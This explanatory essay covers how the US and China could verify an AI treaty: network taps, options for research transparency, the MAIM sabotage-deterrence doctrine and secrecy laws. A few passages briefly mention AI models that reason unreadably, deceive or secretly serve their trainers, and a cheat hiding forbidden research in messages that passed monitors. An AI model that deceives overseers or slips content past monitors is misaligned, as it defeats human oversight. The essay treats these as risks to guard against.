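Nobody has built and tested the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their cable device still needs testing in practice. Their simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/2,500th the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at full speed, and stock exchanges already use taps to record their traffic, but nobody designed those systems for two hostile states that each suspect the other's equipment. A demonstration would need only a small team of engineers for a few months.

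Even if a demonstration succeeded, the taps could record only the traffic of data centres that the verifier knows about. The verifier would still depend on chip tracking and intelligence to find undeclared ones.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, initiated the Berkeley workshop, which about 40 people attended. They mostly agreed that in a first version, the prover should declare its work and the verifier should check it using a closely guarded cluster and devices added to existing data centres. Cankaya described practical demonstrations as still at an early stage and short of engineers and money. The participants also found almost no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The Safe AI Forum paper, which has several Chinese authors, shows some interest there, but a state would have little reason to trust a system that only the other side had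 tested.

Daley suggests joint testing before the two governments settle their negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban and developed much of the monitoring system that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Its work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national trials or unofficial exercises.

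## Could labs publish their research and guard only the weights?

Taps and sealed facilities would let a rival check a lab's work without seeing it. Labs could avoid much of that trouble by publishing the work. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Labs lock up only the model weights and a few other items, so they keep very strong security but give up most of their secrecy. The team does not expect governments to follow the recommendation.

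Its transparency plan compares four options. Each has to let the two governments check each other without relying on trust, protect weights from the most capable states, and keep frontier models available to the public.

### Who would see what?

The team prefers total research transparency, which separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, and only verified outputs of those models may leave. Research data centres train new models and run experiments. Tech companies would still own the research centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the machines there logged their work.

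Each research centre would keep a sealed database for the weights, the models' internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody, including the lab's own staff, could look inside it. Everything else, such as code and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work, would go into an open database. Anyone could request material from the open database, and whatever left the building would become public.

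Outsiders could also buy computing time in the centre and experiment on partly trained models, as the lab's researchers do. The results would leave through the narrow connection described earlier, and users would bid for its bandwidth. A thief could bid too, but would have to hide the stolen weights in files that anyone could inspect.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers work inside a guarded boundary with auditors from both countries. The public sees only reports that both sides have approved and perhaps redacted. The team expects most leaks to come from researchers going home with methods they have memorised.

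Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside. They could not even send out reports, because somebody could hide pieces of the weights in them. Both governments would have to trust auditors they could not question.

The remaining option bans large-scale AI research. Inspectors could enforce it without seeing any code.

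| Option | Who sees new methods | Can researchers go home? | Estimated share of methods leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total research transparency** | Everyone | Yes | 67% |
| **Filtered transparency** | Researchers and auditors; the public may see redacted reports | Yes | 47% |
| **Algorithmic security** | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | No | 14% |
| **Ban on large-scale research** | Nobody, because the research stops | Yes | No estimate |

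### How much would a covert project gain?

The team calls its leak estimates very rough and, because its members are not security experts, asks experts to make better ones. Even total transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it consists of huge training datasets or software built for particular hardware, which are hard to copy. Confining the researchers reduces leaks much more than filtering does, and filtering protects only a little more than publication.

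A covert project's gain also depends on how much progress there is to leak. Suppose better methods multiply the value of each chip by *g* every year, and a share *f* of that progress leaks. After *n* years, the leaks have multiplied the value of the covert project's chips by

*g*<sup>*f* × *n*</sup>

RAND estimates a threefold improvement a year, so *g* is 3. Over five years, the leaks would multiply what the hidden chips can do by about 40 under total transparency, 13 under filtering and 2 under confinement. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. After five years of total transparency, those chips could do what 20 million could do at the start.

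The team proposes making *g* smaller. Governments would steer labs towards progress through bigger training runs, which a covert project cannot copy without chips, and labs that had to publish their methods would have less reason to look for new ones. By the same formula, publication would have to cut the yearly improvement from 3 to about 2.2 to help a covert project no more than filtering would, and to about 1.3 to help it no more than confinement would. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be, and governments could also slow research under the other options.

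### What would openness add to verification?

Publication mainly helps verify whether declared work obeys the rules. A lab might disguise a forbidden training run well enough to fool a small team of overworked government auditors, but it would find it much harder to predict every analysis that academics, competitors and foreign governments might run on the same logs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) how secrecy hampered the small team preparing METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to the risk of AI escaping human control. It could ask whether a lab's models reasoned in a form that people could not read, but it could not ask the lab to describe its training in detail. For months, only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence. When a wider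 group saw the material, they raised many points the first group had not considered. The companies had removed little that mattered to METR's conclusions, but METR could still have missed a danger it had not thought to ask about.

Openness could also make some rules easier to follow. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor them. But each lab has a reason to explore unreadable alternatives, in case a competitor does so first and gains an advantage. If every lab had to publish its methods, competitors would see any such attempt and the advantage would soon disappear.

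The team lists other benefits that have less to do with verification. More safety researchers could work on the latest models. Companies and governments would find it harder to train a model to secretly serve them, because outsiders could follow each step of the training. Courts and legislatures could judge for themselves whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

But the public can only analyse the logs it receives. If a lab can falsify them, everyone will study the same false record, so the agreement would still need the trusted chips, taps or inspectors described earlier. Publication also reveals nothing about undeclared sites. One reader of the scenario told the AI Futures Project that a cheat might hide forbidden research inside messages the monitors had allowed through.

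### What could go wrong?

Publishing methods might speed up research. A critic of the plan reminded the AI Futures Project that Google published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's success. The critic argued that AI has advanced mostly because researchers shared their ideas. Another reader expected companies to invest less in research that competitors could use at once, an effect the team called "a feature, not a bug". Both effects are plausible, since publication helps others build on a discovery but lowers the reward for making it. A third reader thought the team had overestimated the loss of reward, because the first company to use a method still gets a head start.

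Published research might also make old models dangerous. Anyone can download the weights that labs have already released, and a new technique might greatly improve those models. Guarding the weights of new models would not prevent this.

Governments also could not undo publication, because rivals would already know the methods, whereas they could always relax secrecy later. This matters because the agreement might collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. If an AI agreement ended the same way, the United States would have given up much of its lead, and dozens of labs might be close to superintelligence instead of a few. The team wants many companies to catch up because it fears that a single leader could gain too much power, but that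 benefit depends on the agreement surviving.

The team admits that total transparency could discourage some safety research. A company that found deception in its model would have to publish the embarrassing result, so companies might choose easier tests. Under filtering, only auditors and other companies would see the result. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests, but it could not require tests that nobody had thought of yet.

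### Are covert projects or poor regulation the greater danger?

The team chose openness because it worries more about poor regulation than about covert projects. Someone more worried about covert projects could accept every estimate in the plan and still prefer filtering or confinement.

The main evidence on covert projects is that they would be short of chips. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. About half of them are used for AI research, which is 200 times the 500,000 in the scenario's covert project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a project using the chips that escaped tracking would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

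There might be more of those chips, though. The team estimates that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million chips in the world, the upper figure would be 2.8 million. The calculation also assumes that powerful AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If somebody published a method for building it on a small cluster, the shortage of chips would no longer offer much protection.

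Governments may be regulating AI with too little outside scrutiny. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but was not releasing it publicly. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast how far AI was automating AI research. It suggested that carefully designed transparency could help.

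This evidence shows that outsiders lack information, but not that regulators would make better rules if everyone had it. A reader sketched a scenario for the AI Futures Project in which regulators might still fail. An American agency with 200 staff receives complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of data centres on fish. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training method, and companies in Europe and America copy the method before the agency starts talks with Indian regulators. It takes months for anyone to establish that the method may have made models more deceptive.

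Total transparency therefore makes most sense after the two governments have registered nearly all the chips and shown that they can check the logs, and they have not yet done either. Until then, published methods would reach rivals who have plenty of unmonitored compute.

### Should algorithms get the strictest protection instead?

Many people concerned with national security would protect algorithms before weights. Labs are already developing the methods for future models, so if a lab waits until it has a dangerous model to start keeping its methods secret, its rivals may already know how to build one. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a lab with a two-year lead can match a rival that has nine times as many chips.

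Supporters of strict secrecy also think labs could keep these secrets. Perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the important details of a breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor them. Some trading firms keep their methods secret for years, even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

AI labs are probably a long way from that standard. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the American supply chain for AI infrastructure highly exposed to espionage, and says that states besides China have probably penetrated the labs too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. The same month, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where both companies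 do much of their work. Such cases can support either policy. If rivals already have most of the secrets, publishing gives away little, but better security might still protect future ones.

An agreement would make strict secrecy harder, because it might bring foreign auditors into the labs. One critic told the AI Futures Project that AI knowledge should be confined to researchers with security clearances, while Chinese officials work in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. This critic wanted secrecy to slow research, not to preserve an American lead. Another participant objected that once the labs discovered a very efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could use it in secret. This kind of secrecy protects against terrorists and small companies, but less against the two states best able to run a covert project.

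### What do the labs' own practices suggest?

Total transparency would require labs to publish their methods and protect their weights. Chinese labs that release weights would have to stop releasing new ones, and so lose the users who run the models on their own computers. American labs that keep both secret would have to publish the methods that distinguish them from their competitors.

Chinese companies have given away finished models, but that does not show that they would publish their full training records, or that the Chinese government would open its military research. A country that is behind does have more to gain from shared methods, and Astral Codex Ten expects China to find an enforced tie attractive for that reason. China might lose interest if its labs took the lead.

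The leading American labs have the opposite incentive. Cotra thinks governments would have to force them to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, though she would prefer total transparency.

Labs might accept publishing how they use their chips more readily than publishing their methods. Dean and Larsen, who both also worked on *AI 2040*, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that each company log all its computing and publish the share it spent on making models more capable. These figures would reveal a company's priorities but not its methods. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 per cent when a company slows down.

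Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating. They think stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year could still go undetected on the 10,000-chip cluster from earlier, roughly 20 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A rival could use such figures to confirm a large slowdown, but not to rule out a single banned training run.

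## Should states harden their labs if deterrence depends on watching rivals?

Two states that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain each other by spying and threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In its simplest form, which needs no treaty, each state expects rivals to discover and sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Spies gather the evidence that inspectors would gather under an agreement, so a lab that keeps spies out also denies rivals the evidence that deterrence depends on.

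### Why would a state give up its bid?

Hendrycks and colleagues reason in four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower every rival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals cannot accept either outcome.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. Rivals can disable it, beginning with covert tampering and ending, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres.
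4. A state that expects this has little reason to make the attempt.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, however, the rival acts before the AI project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

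For now, rivals can probably see and disable a frontier project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most labs as remarkably lax.

Critics have more doubts that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney noted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States. China might also steal the leading model, and its nuclear weapons could survive an AI-enabled attack. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* rejects the idea that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat to the United States. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay agreed that a small, steady gap would give neither side much reason to sabotage the other.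 This reader thought the danger was an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

The risk of war does not depend on who is right about this. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government may be tempted to attack first if it merely believes a rival is about to gain overwhelming power.

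### Can a lab shut out thieves but not spies?

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to protect their models from terrorists and disloyal employees. But they consider "superpower-proof" security implausible and expect that attempting it would escalate tensions. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, and that they allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. On RAND's scale, the protection they want is roughly SL3, which would not keep out a capable state. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want labs to pursue SL5.

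Deliberately keeping security moderate is risky, because a lab cannot choose which intelligence services get in. A weakness that lets China read a project's plans may also help Russia, and a spy who reaches the plans may also copy the model weights.

MAIM requires that rivals can see what a lab is doing and can damage the lab. Only the ability to damage it requires weak security. A lab could isolate its weights, as the SL5 draft recommends, and still tell a rival how many chips it has, how large its training runs are, and how much of its research is done by AI alone.

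It is much harder to make a lab easy to sabotage but hard to steal from. An intruder who can alter the training code can probably copy it, and perhaps the weights too. But an attacker can disable power and cooling without access to the lab's files. A lab with excellent security could therefore remain visible to rivals and exposed to attacks from outside, but it would block quieter sabotage, such as changes to the training code.

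If cyberattacks stopped working, China would have to choose between doing nothing and doing something more dangerous. Delaney ranks what China might do to an American project, from cyberattacks on training runs to hiring criminals to cut cables, killing researchers, and firing missiles at data centres. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would damage electronics across the country. China is much less likely to use the more severe options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if projects became very resistant to every kind of sabotage short of missile strikes.

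### What might spies get wrong?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold finds the logic of MAIM compelling but doubts that states can watch each other well enough to use it. He identifies four problems.

Spies may underestimate a rival's progress if they track only chips, computing power and data centres, which are relatively easy to observe, because progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

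Progress may also be too fast for states to respond. If a breakthrough led to superintelligence within days, an intelligence agency might not have time to notice it, let alone persuade a government to act. Each side may then expect its rival to attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough, and decide to attack first.

Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, and more in allied European countries. He thinks China can watch American labs more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American labs are poorly guarded and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, even though many of them publish their models. Better security at American labs would therefore mostly reduce what China can see.

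Finally, spying can itself make matters worse, because an agent who enters a lab to find out how close it is to superintelligence can also steal methods that would help the agent's own country get there. The lab cannot reliably tell which the agent came for, so it has the same reason to keep the agent out as a state in Coe and Vaynman's model has to refuse an inspector. A state might also spread false information to make its progress look slower, so even a well-placed spy could send home a misleading report.

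### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an intelligence agency reviews a rival's AI programme once a year. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is making a real bid for superintelligence. The agency notices a real bid 80 per cent of the time, but when there is no bid it still raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that an alarm is right is

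*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the chance of a real bid, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 per cent. Most alarms are false because real bids are rare.

Now suppose the rival becomes more secretive. The agency has to rely more on clues such as chip purchases and new buildings, which an innocent programme also produces. The detection rate falls to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises to 20 per cent, so only about 14 per cent of alarms are correct.

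| In 1,000 reviews, of which 50 involve a real bid | Better visibility | More secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alarms** | 40 | 30 |
| **False alarms** | 95 | 190 |
| **Chance that an alarm is right** | 30% | 14% |
| **Chance of a real bid when there is no alarm** | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Less reliable alarms might seem to make an attack less likely. Whether they do depends on how frightened the watching state is. In a simple calculation, a strike is worthwhile if

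*chance of a real bid* × *harm if the bid succeeds* > *cost of the strike*

If a state thinks a successful bid would do five times as much harm as a strike, it will strike only when the chance of a real bid is above 20 per cent. It would act on an alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time but not on one that is right 14 per cent of the time. Secrecy makes alarms less reliable, so this state holds back, which protects both innocent projects and real bids.

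A state that thinks a rival's successful bid would do ten times as much harm as a strike will attack when the chance that a bid is under way is above 10 per cent. Every alarm meets that threshold with or without the added secrecy, so the state attacks each time. With more secrecy, it attacks twice as many innocent projects and stops fewer real bids.

If a state thinks a rival's superintelligence would do it 50 times as much harm as attacking would, it has reason to attack once it puts the chance of that threat above 2 per cent. With better visibility, a review that finds nothing leaves the chance at 1.2 per cent, so the state waits. With more secrecy, the chance is still 2.6 per cent after such a review, so the state has reason to attack even though it has found nothing. This is the relevant case because MAIM assumes that states will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival.

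False alarms also accumulate. Over ten yearly reviews, an innocent programme has a 65 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm if visibility is better, and an 89 per cent chance if there is more secrecy. Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, warned in their 2025 commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

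Secrecy also gives a state less reason to behave well. Suppose its rival strikes after every alarm and each strike succeeds. Let *G* be the value of a successful bid, and let *S* be the damage that a strike does beyond stopping the bid. A state that makes a bid gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *S* if somebody does. A state that makes no bid still loses *S* when there is a false alarm. It does better to make no bid if

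(1 − *d*) × *G* < (*d* − *f*) × *S*

With better visibility, the threat of a strike deters a state as long as the prize is worth less than 3.5 times the damage from a strike, but with more secrecy it deters only if the prize is worth less than the damage itself. The threat weakens partly because the rival misses more real bids, and partly because a state that makes no bid is less protected from attack.

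### Would states attack each other anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that an opaque race with heavily hardened labs would be worse because it would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They propose that states discuss in advance which activities they consider intolerable, begin with mild sabotage, and develop ways to verify each other's claims.

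This reply is good if frightened states would attack rival projects even without such a doctrine. If they would not, adopting MAIM could create a new danger. Experts disagree widely about whether states would attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict, and research by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a one in four chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

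The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from a rival's superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this argument but warns that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Where is the red line?

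A missile launch is easy to recognize, but AI improves in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. One of MAIM's authors replied below their essay that a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would be a clear red line. Such a project would probably take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague threat can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

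However, the proposed red line would be very hard to detect from outside a lab. AI systems run experiments on the same chips that human researchers use. Even METR found much of the evidence inside Anthropic ambiguous, and a foreign spy would usually have less evidence.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), finds Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning about inspections circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks the state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and that other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

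Hendrycks and Khoja avoid the circularity by starting with espionage and adding verification later. This could work while labs are easy to spy on. If labs became much more secure before the two governments had agreed on inspections, the watching state would lose the evidence it gets from espionage and have no inspections to replace it.

### Is sabotage enough of a threat?

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. If an intruder corrupts a training run, the lab can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. He recommends setting red lines earlier, for instance at the manufacture of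 advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those activities are easier to monitor, but restricting them would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the project continues, because the rival has to spend time and money on defences and may choose safer research methods to avoid further attacks. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, while Abecassis thinks one could plausibly happen too fast for anyone to respond. Their argument is a more modest case for MAIM, since slowing a bid for superintelligence achieves much less than preventing one.

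Rehman and colleagues argue that a state has little incentive to give in to the threat, because it would lose its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. In the formula above, *S* would then be close to zero, and only perfect detection could remove the temptation to cheat. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat to especially risky methods, so that a state could comply and keep the rest of its programme. This improves the incentive to comply, but the rival must then distinguish risky from permitted research, which secrecy makes harder.

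The RAND researchers also called MAIM's threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. A state would need good evidence of such a bid to convince others that sabotage was self-defence.

### Does hardening look like preparation for a bid?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that fortifies its AI projects and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation gives its rivals ample evidence that its intentions are belligerent. This evidence is weaker if many states without such intentions would do the same.

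Suppose again that there is a 5 per cent chance of a real bid, and that 90 per cent of states making one would harden their labs. If 60 per cent of other states would harden theirs too, for fear of thieves, then seeing a state do so raises the estimated chance of a real bid only from 5 to about 7 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others would, the estimate rises to 32 per cent. An agreement not to fortify data centres would therefore make fortification much more suspicious. Without one, a lab that improves its security may just be worried about hackers. Refusing to explain what the security protects is probably better evidence of bad intentions than the security itself.

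Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, recommends hardening as a way to keep the peace. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that both protect, disperse and conceal their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making early strikes part of the system. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, and favours making the AI ecosystem more resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

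The nuclear comparison is limited because protecting a missile lets a state retaliate, while protecting an AI project lets it finish building the AI. Mazarr is not very worried about that, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone sudden control over everyone else. If he is wrong, hardening protects what the rival fears. The disagreement about hardening is therefore largely about how quickly a lead in AI could become decisive.

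Mazarr's plan also conflicts with itself. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but American intelligence would learn less if China followed his advice and concealed its infrastructure. Stronger buildings and spare capacity do not create this problem.

Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. A promise made today might not bind the country if AI made it far more powerful, and its leaders or their intentions might change. But a rival that is unsure whether overwhelming superiority is possible might need only modest reassurance. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI model behaves. This kind of reassurance also depends on verification, because a rival would want evidence that the models in use followed those rules.

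### Which kinds of hardening disturb deterrence?

The effect depends on what the measure prevents a rival from doing:

| Measure | What a rival can no longer do | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolating model weights** | Catch up by stealing a model | Leads may last longer, but visibility need not suffer |
| **Keeping spies away from plans and staff** | Learn what the project is for | More mistaken alarms, unless the lab provides other evidence |
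| **Protecting training code from tampering** | Quietly slow the project | More violent options remain |
| **Fortifying or dispersing data centres** | Reliably destroy the project | A bid may succeed even if the rival sees it |
| **Concealing sites and computing capacity** | Notice a bid in time | More missed bids and false alarms |

Concealment most directly undermines the monitoring that MAIM requires and does little to prevent theft. But physical protection can weaken deterrence almost as much. Suppose the rival has the better visibility from the earlier example, but underground data centres halve the chance that a strike stops the project. The threat then deters a state only if the prize is worth less than about 1.2 times the damage from a strike, down from 3.5 times.

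Protecting weights has a less obvious drawback, because a state that can steal the leading model has less reason to bomb the data centre. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay called stealing weights arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. But Delaney points out that a shortage of chips might keep China from competing even with the same models. Theft also supplies covert projects, so a state that wants an agreement has good reason to prevent theft and reassure its rival in other ways.

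### Could agreed verification replace espionage?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to eventually supplement espionage. At declared sites it could probably replace much of the spying, because an agreed check gives an innocent state a way to clear itself, which even excellent spying does not.

In the invented example with better visibility, perfect detection would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 30 to 34 per cent. Keeping detection at 80 per cent but cutting false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent would raise that chance to 81 per cent. If unusual activity at a data centre set off an alarm, the centre's owner could let inspectors compare the sealed records with the work it had declared. A state that relied only on spies might have to decide whether to strike without asking for an explanation, because asking could expose its source.

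Agreed checks can also reveal less about a lab's methods than spying does. A spy who copies a training log gets the methods along with the evidence, while a network tap that sends out only hashes reveals neither. But the hashes are of little use unless the lab will account for them later, and Abecassis warns that any transparency a state obtained through threats would need the utmost scrutiny.

Delaney thinks verification research is worthwhile whether one favours MAIM or an American race, because it would let governments enforce a pause if they later wanted one. Harack and colleagues expect verification to take about five years, and labs could harden well before then. To avoid a blind period, governments would have to start disclosing basic facts, such as chip numbers and the sizes of training runs, while their rivals can still check them by other means. Satellites and spies would still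 be needed to find undeclared sites.

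## What would classifying frontier AI do to verification?

A lab that wants to reassure a rival state can reveal its chip numbers today, but not if its own government has classified them. Classifying information means formally restricting it to people the government has approved, and anyone who shares it without permission may go to prison.

Classification is a form of secrecy and does not guarantee security. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from Harry Truman until he became president, yet Soviet agents inside the project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. But governments usually combine classification with guards, vetting and isolated computers, which do make theft harder.

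### What do American secrecy laws cover?

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the ordinary rules for classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or commissioned it, and only if they can describe how its release would damage national security. A training method that a company invents with its own money usually falls outside these rules. The government could make such methods eligible for classification by hiring the lab for secret work or taking over its research.

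A 1950 law makes it a crime for federal employees to give classified information to a foreign government's agent unless the president or the head of their agency has specifically authorised it. Employees would therefore need that authorisation to share classified information about AI with a Chinese inspector. The president could also declassify only the facts that inspectors needed, such as the total number of chips.

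The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is stricter. Its category of Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946, covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government got a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

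Restricted Data does not include AI research, so Congress would have to create an equivalent category for it, and courts might reject that category as a restriction on speech. But the nuclear rules already affect some AI tests. In 2024 the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons began testing an Anthropic model in a classified environment to find out whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. An inspector who wanted to read the questions in such a test might need access to Restricted Data.

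Congress has made an arms-control exception to this strictest category. Since 1994 the president has been able to authorise the Energy Department to share Restricted Data with another country when verifying a treaty requires it. The two countries must first conclude a formal agreement, which goes to Congress. The United States and Russia discussed such an agreement in 1995, but Russia broke off the talks that year.

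Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. The inventor needs a permit to tell anyone else about the invention, and the office would consult the agency that wanted the order before granting a permit to tell a foreign inspector. These orders apply to patent applications, so they have little effect on a lab that keeps its best methods as trade secrets.

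Export controls are more likely to affect an inspection. Under the American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and a brief look at an item may not do so. So an inspector who counted chips and checked seals would probably receive nothing the rules cover. Letting the inspector copy the model weights would probably count as a release, and discussing training methods might too. The Commerce Department could license either.

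### What does Chinese law allow?

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest that officials have designated as secret. The law lists economic development, science and technology among these matters, along with defence and diplomacy. Chinese officials can therefore probably classify a company's research more easily than American officials can.

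The law also requires organisations to protect data that become a state secret only when combined. Daley described this danger, in which a year of harmless reports on chip use reveals how a lab works. A Chinese official might approve each report and still object to handing over the whole series.

Chinese organisations may give state secrets to foreigners only under separate government rules. The previous version of the law required approval from a national ministry or a provincial authority, and a signed confidentiality agreement. The 2024 version does not name the official who decides. For inspections under a treaty with the United States, the national leadership would almost certainly decide. Sharing even unclassified records could be difficult, because the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official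 approval. An agreement would have to settle whether this ban covers giving data to inspectors.

| Legal tool | What it could keep secret | What a rival's inspector could lawfully see | Who could allow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary US classification** | Information the government owns or controls | Only unclassified facts | The president or an agency head |
| **Restricted Data** | Nuclear weapons data, including some test questions | Data needed to verify a treaty, under a formal agreement | The president, after sending the agreement to Congress |
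| **Invention secrecy order** | An invention in a patent application | Nothing about the invention without a permit | The patent office, with the agency that wanted the order |
| **US export controls** | Controlled technology, perhaps including weights and code | Probably chips, seals and buildings | The Commerce Department |
| **China's state-secrets law** | Defence, economic and scientific matters that officials designate | Only matters that officials have not designated | For a treaty, probably the national leadership |

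None of these laws makes inspection impossible, but data centre staff could not grant inspectors permission themselves. The two governments would have to decide in advance what the staff could show.

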